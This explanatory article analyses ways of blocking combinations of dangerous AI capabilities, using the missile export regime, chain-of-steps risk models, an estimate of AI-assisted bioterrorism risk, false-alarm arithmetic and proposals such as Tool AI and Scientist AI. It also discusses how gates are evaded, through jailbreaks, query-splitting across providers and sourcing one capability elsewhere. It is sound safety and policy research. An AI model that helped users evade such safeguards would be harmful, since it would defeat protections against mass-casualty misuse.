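# Blocking combinations of dangerous AI capabilities instead of single capabilities

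## What it means to block a combination

Many of the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could contribute to a disaster require several abilities at once. People who want to prevent the disaster can take one of those abilities away, or they can leave each ability available and stop anyone from using them together. Governments have applied a version of the second approach to missiles since 1987.

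The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), a complete rocket or drone belongs to the most restricted class, Category I, if it can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Both conditions must hold, so a rocket that flies 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg falls into the less restricted Category II, and one that can carry 500 kg but cannot fly 300 km is in neither category's list of complete rockets. The payload threshold reflects the likely weight of a country's first, crude nuclear weapon, and the range threshold the distances in most strategic theatres. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) still refers to the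 March 2024 edition of the annex, so these thresholds remain current.

The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" Category I transfers whatever their purpose, while governments generally decide on other listed items case by case. A satellite launcher that meets both thresholds is a Category I item, so the rule restricts some peaceful rockets even though the guidelines are meant not to impede national space programmes. A rocket with a lighter load flies further, so the annex requires governments to consider the trade-off between range and payload when they review a sale.

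A government can loosen a threshold of this kind without changing its numbers. In 2020, the United States began treating a selected group of Category I drones, none able to exceed 800 km per hour, as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. This in effect added speed as a third condition. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department went further in September 2025, deciding to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which lie outside the regime.

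### Capabilities, gates and substitutes

A *capability* is something that an AI system, or a person using one, can reliably do. Capabilities are *jointly necessary* for an outcome if the outcome does not occur whenever any of them is missing and nothing replaces it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that can issue an itinerary for a trip to Paris only if it can book both a flight and a hotel.

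Suppose a family wants to prevent its AI assistant from booking a surprise holiday, which would require the assistant to find a flight and pay for it. *Removal* makes a model unable to do something. For example, the developer might leave everything about airline booking out of the training data. A *gate* leaves the ability in place but controls its use, for example by asking a parent to approve every payment. A *combination gate* acts only when several abilities or permissions occur together. It would let the assistant look up flights and pay for groceries, but would ask for approval when a payment followed a flight search. A *substitute* is another source of the blocked ability, such as a second assistant or a travel agent.

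A *permission* concerns what a system may reach or change, such as the family's credit card. Having the card determines whether an assistant can pay, however brilliant or clumsy it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this idea into "affordances", the resources and openings that an environment offers a system, and "permissions", the system's authorisations to use them.

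Joint necessity has an awkward consequence for safety checks, which Spera sets out formally. Write cl(A) for everything that a system can reach from a starting set of capabilities A. Let there be one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden result f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two agents that hold one capability each can fail an inspection as a pair even though each would pass alone. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known this, and presents the contribution as applying it to AI agents. Of 900 records of tasks using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one dependency of this "and" type. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure is little evidence of how often serious harms have the same structure. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method.

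More than one combination of capabilities may also lead to the same harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide to designing safety tests, says that most threat models need several capabilities "or at least have multiple paths that might lead to harm". Spera calls a combination a minimal unsafe set if it is sufficient for harm but would not be if any capability were removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain such a set. For example, the family's assistant could arrange a surprise holiday by train instead of by plane. A gate on flight searches followed by payments would miss the train journey, whereas a gate on payments alone would catch both. Blocking a combination therefore requires a fuller list of the routes to harm than blocking an ability that all the routes share.

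Even the items on such a list depend on a judgement about where one capability ends and another begins. Gekker and colleagues note that finding security flaws in software could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. They advise evaluators to focus on capabilities that would make a critical difference, including any *bottleneck*, the necessary step that most limits a given actor's chance of success. The bottleneck depends on the actor as well as the task. For example, general programming skill does not hold back a professional software developer.

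### Gating and shaping

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad ways AI developers can keep a dangerous ability from users, called gating and shaping. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Gating capabilities* means stopping users from using harmful skills that the model still has. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate monitoring models over its inputs and outputs, or offer the risky abilities only to users whose identity and profession they have checked. *Shaping capabilities* means producing a model that lacks the harmful knowledge. Developers can filter the training data or try to erase specific knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. Shaping corresponds to removal, and a combination gate is one form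 of gating.

Refusal training is hard to classify because it changes the model itself and so resembles shaping. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups refusal with "intrinsic" limits on a model, alongside the much stronger claim that a system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it. Clymer and colleagues class refusal as gating, which seems more accurate because a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get past the refusals) recovers the ability. Their simulation of a safeguard failure likewise assumes that the assistant then behaves like the unprotected version.

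Their model treats a gate as a cost in time. Suppose that a novice needs r answers from the assistant and makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards the work takes r/Q days and gives a probability of success p_pre(r/Q). If getting past the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, the novice reaches the same probability later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The gate prevents harm to the extent that people give up before then. Removing knowledge from the model would lower a different term in the equation, p_pre, because persistent prompting cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks.

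Clymer and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each method. Tests by the American and British government AI institutes in 2024 showed that the models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Unlearning was fragile, and the value of filtering training data was still unclear, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, describes unlearning as effective at making models safer, though with the loss of some beneficial uses.

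### Capability profiles

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule of thumb for judging how dangerous a model is from its "capability profile", meaning its abilities taken together. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its profile would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that someone misused the model or that the model itself pursued harmful goals. Examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The researchers listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, long-horizon planning and offensive cyber skills. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these, but left the question of which combinations are worst to further research.

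Their test checks whether a capability profile is enough for harm, but a combination gate also requires every capability in the profile to be necessary. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks. A model with an incomplete profile may therefore be dangerous with such help, while good controls may make a model with the full profile safe. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly treats capabilities as sources of risk, with the harm depending on how they combine with the setting in which people use the system.

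Profiles have since become more like measurements. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, has one profile entry for each stage of a path to misuse. The last entry is a pair of numbers that measure how often the model does not comply with harmful requests and how severe its answers are when it does. Severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. But the entry also combines two things that anyone choosing a safeguard needs to distinguish, because the refusal rate measures a barrier to using the model's capabilities, while severity comes closer to measuring a capability itself.

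Some harms require no elaborate combination of capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in a suitable workflow, but also that a single narrow ability can have grave consequences if it operates through a powerful interface. A combination gate offers little protection in the second case.

### Where to block a combination

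In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the route from an ability to a harm the Misuse Chain. An actor first acquires the AI and non-AI capabilities the misuse requires, then carries it out. The misuse causes harm by some path, such as the spread of a false story, and society then responds. Interventions can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate the harm, or punish and learn from the misuse.

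Anderljung and Hazell describe capability restrictions as "often a blunt tool". Such restrictions apply long before any harm occurs, when the developer knows little about what the user intends. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone who defends it. They also report that the image generator DALL-E 2 declined to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Later interventions can take account of what someone made and did with it. They still favour restrictions on capabilities where later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large or a well-targeted restriction exists. A combination gate is meant to be better targeted, and it can be placed at three points.

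One place to block a combination is inside a single system, whose operator can see all the permissions it has granted. Stix and colleagues recommend the established security principle of least privilege, under which a system receives only the permissions its task requires. A combination gate is less restrictive because it allows each permission on its own and forbids only particular sets, as some recent rules for AI agents do.

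A provider can also try to block combinations across one user's requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that some combinations of individually safe queries can be unsafe, and a filter that examines each query separately will miss them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers could aim their filters better by looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends and eventually bans an account that keeps making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that the user cannot easily open a new one. This still relies on individual requests looking suspicious. To detect innocent-looking requests that add up to something harmful, the provider would have to keep and compare more of what people ask, which would reduce their privacy. A user could also avoid detection by taking half of the questions to another company.

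The remaining place to block a combination is across separate organisations. A fake political campaign on social media needs persuasive text and accounts that appear authentic. The AI company controls the supply of text and the platform controls the accounts. Anderljung and Hazell mention identity checks or a small subscription fee as ways for the platform to limit fake accounts. Spera's result applies here because each organisation can inspect its own contribution and correctly find it harmless, so they have to share information to detect the combination. The MTCR guidelines provide for governments to exchange relevant information for much the same reason.

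### Harm prevented and use lost

Nearly every safeguard also obstructs some legitimate activity, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to assess it with two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares what a safeguard does to each:

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

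A true positive is a misuse that the safeguard catches, and a false positive is a legitimate use that it catches by mistake. A higher ratio of true to false positives is better. (One sentence in the paper inverts this ratio, but the formula and the rest of the argument are consistent with the version given here.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a safeguard does more good than harm when the product exceeds 1, ignoring the cost of running it.

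The formula shows why combination gates are appealing. Suppose that every misuse requires abilities A and B. A gate on A affects everyone who uses A, while a gate on the combination affects only people who use both. That group cannot be larger, so false positives fall or stay the same. The combination gate catches as many misuses as the gate on A if it can observe both abilities, but it misses every misuser who obtains B somewhere it cannot observe.

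A safeguard with a better ratio is not always a better safeguard, as the invented figures in the table show. The table lists net gains as multiples of the total benefit from legitimate use.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Legitimate benefit lost | Targetedness Ratio | Net gain if Value Ratio is 0.1 | Net gain if Value Ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination gate | 80% | 2% | 40 | +0.06 | +7.98 |
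| Removal of one capability | 90% | 30% | 3 | −0.21 | +8.70 |

When the possible harm is small compared with the benefits, removal loses more in benefits than it prevents in harm, so the gate is worth having. But when the possible harm is ten times the benefits, the extra tenth of harm that removal prevents outweighs all the legitimate use it destroys. The result depends on the percentages in the second and third columns, which people have to find by experiment for real systems. Almost any safeguard can prevent more harm by obstructing more people, so a fair comparison also has to hold either the harm prevented or the legitimate use lost fixed. For example, it could measure whether removing one capability or blocking the combination prevents more harm for the same loss of legitimate use.

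## Models that treat catastrophe as a chain of necessary steps

When a harm needs several steps to succeed in turn, its probability is a product. If the steps are S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, the chance that someone completes all of them is

P(success) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of completing a step among people who have completed the earlier ones. This condition matters because people who are good at one task are often good at related tasks. Suppose one person in ten can write a good play and one in ten can direct one. If the two talents are unrelated, one person in a hundred can do both. But if the same people have both talents, one in ten can do both, and multiplying the two rates gives an answer ten times too low.

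Halving the chance of success at any step halves the chance of catastrophe, so a safeguard of that strength is equally useful anywhere in the chain. AI can raise a step's chance of success only as far as 100%, so it can at most double a 50% chance but can increase a 1% chance a hundredfold. Uplift, the improvement in a person's performance with AI, can therefore be largest at the least likely step. Uplift at several steps also multiplies, so an AI system that doubles the chance of success at each of three steps makes catastrophe eight times as likely, although a developer who tested the three abilities separately would find only a doubling in each test.

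### Substitutes in the formula

A substitute changes the logic of the chain from "A and B" to "(A or A′) and B", where A′ is another source of capability A. Write a, a′ and b for the chances that each source works. If an actor can try both A and A′, and they fail independently, the chance of success is

P = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − a′)] × b

Removing A sets a to zero, which leaves a′ × b. An actor who has time to try only one source will choose the better one, so the bracket becomes the larger of a and a′.

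Suppose a harm requires three capabilities, A, B and C, and one AI provider offers them all. An actor who relies on the provider has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the step that needs A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, or 1% overall. With other sources, the chances are 0.4 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C. The actor has time to try only one source per capability. The provider can either remove a capability or operate a combination gate that never fails on requests to its own service.

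| Safeguard | What the actor gets elsewhere | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1% |
| Removal of A | A | 0.8% |
| Removal of B | B | 0.1% |
| Removal of C | C | 0.1% |
| Gate on A, B and C together | A | 0.8% |
| Gate on B and C together | B or C | 0.1% |
| Gate on any two of the three | A, and either B or C | 0.08% |

Removing A prevents only a fifth of the harm, since 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 still gives 0.8%. The gate on all three does no better, because the actor can avoid it by getting A elsewhere. Such a gate prevents only as much harm as removing the capability that is easiest to replace, so a developer can prevent more by removing one that is harder to replace.

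The gate on B and C prevents as much harm as removing either one, and people who need only one of them can still use it. The gate on any two capabilities prevents slightly more harm than removing any single one. A provider should therefore build a combination gate from capabilities with poor substitutes and be wary of adding conditions, because each extra condition spares some legitimate users but also gives the actor another way around the gate.

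### Weak and powerful actors

A chain of steps that is easy for a government can be almost impossible for one person. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a chain model to work out which kind of actor would probably be responsible if a biological catastrophe occurred. It describes each actor by a single quantity, power.

Their first assumption is that the chance of success at each step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply and levels off near certainty. A standard curve of this shape is

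s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

where x is the actor's power, d is the power that gives an even chance, and k sets the steepness. A harder step has a larger d. They also assumed that power follows a power law, as the sizes of cities roughly do. The number of actors n(x) is then proportional to x^(−α) for some positive α, so there are many weak actors and very few powerful ones. With N independent steps of equal difficulty, the expected number of successes by actors of power x is proportional to

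n(x) × s(x)^N

Weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones but less likely to complete every step. Sandberg and Nelson found that when the chain is long, the difference in ability usually outweighs the difference in numbers, so the likely perpetrator is powerful. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

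| Necessary steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |

An AI system that reliably performs a step for anyone who asks effectively deletes that step. Deleting one of the six steps raises the number of successes by weak actors from 1 to 10, while deleting three raises it from 1 to 1,000. Most of the extra danger therefore comes from having the three abilities together, which is a reason to pay attention to combinations. However, restoring any one of the three steps cuts the number from 1,000 to 100. Removing a single ability from the AI system can do this without anyone having to detect a combination, provided that no substitute for that ability exists.

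The table also shows why the formula must use conditional probabilities. The average chance of success per step, over all 1,000,100 actors, is almost exactly 10%. Using that average for all six steps gives one expected success in total, but the true figure is 54, because the few actors who are likely to pass the first step are also likely to pass the others.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that when they do, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose an actor's chances of completing three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Making the first two certain raises the overall chance by less than a quarter, while doubling the third doubles it. If an AI system had made the first two certain, a gate that only removed this help would inconvenience many people and reduce the risk by less than a fifth.

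Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a step of this kind. He estimates that one step towards a global biological catastrophe is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He says progress in biotechnology has made the earlier steps easier, which has drawn attention to the many people who might now complete them. He thinks the hard step depends on information nobody can calculate in advance, so even a superintelligent AI could not skip it. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could succeed. He would therefore put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into intelligence work, because a programme capable of completing the hard step would be large enough to notice.

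Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says concluded that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. Their abstract reports nearly the opposite for long chains, and its finding about the hardest step supports his reasoning. The two papers disagree more about whether such an extreme step exists than about the model. Montague bases his estimate on argument, in what he calls "the absence of empirical data", and it covers only agents that are new to the people defending against them and could cause a global catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* likewise rates well-intentioned accidents as much less likely than deliberate misuse to cause catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity.

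If Montague is right, AI abilities that help with the easier steps make little difference to the worst outcomes, whether or not anyone blocks their combination, but if he is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the number of people who can complete the other steps matters a great deal.

### An estimate with real numbers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a chain of this kind to estimate the annual probability that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates that the probability is 0.15% without further advances in AI, and that it would rise to 1.0% if AI systems acquired two specified abilities and nobody added safeguards.

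Righetti defines thresholds for two AI abilities, coaching people through laboratory work and helping them plan. AI reaches the first threshold when, in a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to complete a specified laboratory task. It reaches the second when a panel of experts judges the plans people make with its help to be satisfactory.

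Righetti estimates four of the model's six inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and everyone else he considers relevant. The table gives those figures in that order.

| Input | Without the two AI abilities | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
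| Share whom others would still catch or stop | 67%; 33%; 33% | Unchanged |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The effect of a ten-percentage-point gain in a chain model depends on the starting value. Going from 1% to 11% multiplies that factor by eleven, whereas going from 50% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.2. A trial that reports only the gain in percentage points therefore omits the starting value, which is needed to calculate the effect. In Righetti's scenario, two inputs change, and because the model multiplies them, their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

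Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the annual probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without the two abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain inputs, such as the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean AI might have no effect. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. He puts the cost of the increase at roughly $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, his estimate would reach 50,000 deaths a year.

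The central figures are also approximate. Multiplying the rounded inputs for each group and adding the results gives about 0.17% without the two abilities, close to the published figure, but about 2.4% with them, which differs more from the published figure. The published figures come from simulations that draw each input from a range, which may explain the difference. The difference is small compared with the ranges, but it is a reason not to treat the sevenfold increase as precise.

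Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year rising to 0.6%. Their agreement is only modest support, because they had read Righetti's reasoning before answering and had little more data than he did.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) explains what data would be needed. The paper sets out pairs of scenarios, identical except that in one of them the actor uses AI, and compares the chance of success at each of six steps. At any step there are four possible results for a pair: success in both, failure in both, success only with AI, or success only without it. The effect of AI on the chance of success is therefore

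uplift = P(success only with AI) − P(success only without AI)

If AI helps 15 people in 100 succeed who would have failed, and causes 5 to fail who would have succeeded, the uplift is ten percentage points. The paper found that there was no data on these terms for real biological risks, so analysts had to rely on expert judgement. Some of the experiments needed to get that data would be too dangerous to justify. Trials have since measured parts of the problem.

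Another difficulty is that the probability and size of a harm depend on each other. An actor who aims for something more damaging may find it harder to carry out, and a more alarming outbreak may provoke a stronger public response. The paper also assumed, based on the tools of 2024, that AI could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. An AI system that could do so would shorten the chain, and short chains favour weak actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

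Righetti says he models only one kind of threat, and that attacks by states need separate analysis. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author. They argue that the field's focus on lone actors leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". A safeguard that greatly reduces Righetti's 1.0% might do little against them, since they can hire people to supply whatever an AI provider withholds.

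### False alarms

Chain models also help predict how many legitimate users a gate will affect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider of A, B and C has a million users, 10 of whom are malicious and need all three capabilities. Among legitimate users, 10% need A, 5% need B and 2% need C. The provider can see everything its users do and flags anyone whose activity meets the gate's condition.

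If the legitimate needs are independent, the share of users who need all three is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000 (100 people).

| Condition for a flag | Legitimate users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 10 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Any two of the three | 7,800 | 10 | About 1 in 780 |
| B and C | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 101 |
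| A, B and C | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| A, B and C, if 1,000 specialists need all three | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 101 |

These differences determine what the provider can reasonably do after a flag. A small team could review 110 accounts by hand and talk to the people involved, but nobody could do that for 100,000 accounts. Suspending them all would punish about 10,000 innocent people for each malicious one. So a provider that gated A alone could impose only a mild measure, such as an extra question, which a determined actor would probably get past.

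The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because capabilities that are useful together for harm are often useful together in some profession. If a thousand specialists need all three capabilities, the gate becomes about nine times less accurate. In the extreme case, where every legitimate user of C also needs A and B, the gate on all three flags 20,000 legitimate users, the same number as a gate on C alone. A provider should therefore measure how often legitimate users need the capabilities together before choosing a combination gate. Multiplying the separate rates can give a badly wrong estimate, for the same reason that it fails with playwrights and directors. The provider could also check the specialists' credentials once and exempt them, if malicious users cannot easily pass the check.

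In the two sets of invented numbers, the gates that reduce the actor's chance of success more also cause more false alarms. The gate on all three has the fewest false alarms, but it reduces the actor's chance only from 1% to 0.8%. The gate on B and C reduces it to 0.1%, but causes ten times as many false alarms if needs are independent. The gate on any two reduces it slightly further, but flags almost eight times as many legitimate users as the gate on B and C.

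Combination gates work less well when the provider can see only part of what people do. Suppose that each person, malicious or not, has a 70% chance of getting each capability from this provider and otherwise gets it elsewhere. A gate on A now catches 7 of the 10 malicious users on average. A gate on all three catches only 3.4, because a user must get all three capabilities from this provider to be caught, and 0.7³ is about 0.34. A gate on any two still catches about 8.

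This failure does not change the share of flags that are correct. The gate on all three now misses two thirds of the people it is meant to catch, but it also flags only 34 legitimate users instead of 100, so 1 flag in 11 is still correct. Someone who judged the gate by reviewing flagged accounts would find it as accurate as before.

### An adversary who adapts

So far the malicious users have split their activity by chance. If they know about the gate on all three capabilities, each of them can deliberately get one elsewhere. The gate then catches none of them but still flags legitimate users.

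The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of biological threats used a chain model called an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. Engineers developed event trees for hazards such as storms and reactor accidents. The assessment treated attackers' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed this approach in 2008 in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. It concluded that event trees alone are insufficient for terrorism because attackers, unlike storms, observe defences and choose their actions accordingly.

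The objection makes a large difference in the example of A, B and C. With a perfect gate on all three, the actor's chance of success is 0.8% if A comes from elsewhere and 0.1% if B or C does. An analyst who assumed the actor picks which one to get elsewhere at random, with equal odds, would report the average, 0.33%. An actor who makes the best choice, A, has a 0.8% chance, more than twice as high.

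The committee recommended using other methods as well as event trees. The simplest is a decision tree, in which the analyst replaces each random guess about the attacker's behaviour with the choice that would do the most expected damage. Another is a model with three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. If d is the defence, a the attack and m the later response, the defender wants to find

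min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − reduction(d, a, m)]

The committee acknowledged that this method is very conservative, because it prepares for the worst attack the attacker can manage. An attacker who wants something other than maximum damage will do less harm than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the attacker can see the defences. That is reasonable for a national vaccine stockpile, but an AI provider can keep the details of a gate secret. If the provider does so, the attacker may have to guess which capability to get elsewhere, and the true risk in the example could be closer to 0.33% than to 0.8%. The secrecy may not last long, since users can learn a good deal about a rule by noticing when it stops them.

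The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It considered this a relatively cheap way for decision makers to find out what they have overlooked, including routes missing from the tree. Red teaming reveals weaknesses but does not directly show how to divide a budget among defences, which still requires estimates of probability and damage.

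## Arguments for keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Chain models start from a harm and list the steps towards it, while other arguments start from the AI system and identify which of its general properties are dangerous together. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) names autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

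Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A strongly general system has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. Self-driving cars are autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is general, but Aguirre counts it as neither autonomous nor expert.

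Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Until recently only humans had all three, and he thinks the combination is what makes people so effective. A system with all three could replace a worker entirely, and many such systems could replace a company or a government. If a system lacks one of them, people keep an advantage because they still choose the actions, do the difficult work or handle tasks outside the system's domain. He expects many of the dangers, including war between great powers and extreme concentration of power, to remain even if developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

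### Tool AI and its limits

Aguirre would have developers build "Tool AI", which stays out of the triple intersection. He would allow all three pairs of properties:

- A personal assistant could be general and autonomous if its abilities were modest.
- A self-driving car could be autonomous and expert at driving.
- A question-answering system could be general and highly intelligent if it left all action to people.

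He thinks such systems can still do harm, and compares the difference between a tool and full artificial general intelligence (AGI) to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. His proposed rules become stricter as a system gains more of the three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
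| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, controllability and a permanent off switch, among other things |
| RT-4 | Any system above a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

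Because new regulation takes years, Aguirre would change liability law first. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that anyone was at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would owe the damages and have to settle the shares among themselves. A developer could choose which property to give up, and would return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

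The tiers and the liability rule are combination gates written into law, but the computing limit behind RT-4 restricts a single ingredient of powerful AI, whatever the system is for. Aguirre proposes a maximum of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to produce a system and 10²⁰ per second to run it. He roughly equates the second figure to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The count includes every model that contributed to an output, even a large model whose answers someone used to train a smaller one, so a developer could not avoid the limit by dividing the work among several models.

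Aguirre calls computation a blunt proxy for danger. A limit on computation would probably not prevent an AGI capable of severe disruption unless it were quite low. It would also become less effective over time. He cites research showing that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, developers could match today's performance with a sixteenth of the computation after three years, and regulators would have to lower the limit to about 6 × 10²⁵.

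He would also let developers combine limited components into a larger system that is general and highly capable, but only if people could strictly control it. Spera's result about agents that pass inspection separately but fail as a pair applies here. A regulator would have to assign a tier to the whole system, since every component might belong in a lower tier.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires all three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Aguirre's autonomy corresponds roughly to the last two, and generality is not a separate pillar.

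The "Scientist AI" proposal would keep an AI's intelligence but remove its goals. A world model would generate theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. Given the theories and the data, each answer would have only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would report that probability regardless of how doing so affected the world.

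Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns to report accurate probabilities for two categories has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developer gives mistakes about one category twice the weight. Even accurate forecasts can affect events. For example, a published election forecast can change how people vote. The researchers would therefore ask the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

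The proposal is a research plan, and its safety argument is strongest for an ideal system that real training can only approximate. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring their system closer to that ideal, but think it makes current AI agents more dangerous. If they succeeded, the system would be general and intelligent but passive, which is the third of Aguirre's pairs. Aguirre's liability rule would reward developers for keeping a system passive, while the design by Bengio and colleagues is meant to give the system no goals to pursue.

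### Limiting control and knowledge

A third proposal would leave intelligence alone and restrict what surrounds it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates three things that people often call intelligence. Intelligence proper, I, is skill at picking which ideas are worth testing. Knowledge, K, is what a system can look up without running experiments or gaining new access. Control, C, is the set of actions that it can carry out with its current permissions and tools. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and adds three routes to real-world impact:

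competence = IKC + KC + C = C × (1 + K + IK)

The first term covers discovery, the second the use of known procedures, and the third the exercise of authority without much understanding, as when a mediocre ruler inherits a powerful state. Control multiplies every term, so halving it halves competence. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence by at most half, from 2C to 3C, and reaches that maximum only when knowledge is complete. Control ranks above intelligence because of how Luuk constructed the formula, so the formula illustrates his argument more than it supports it.

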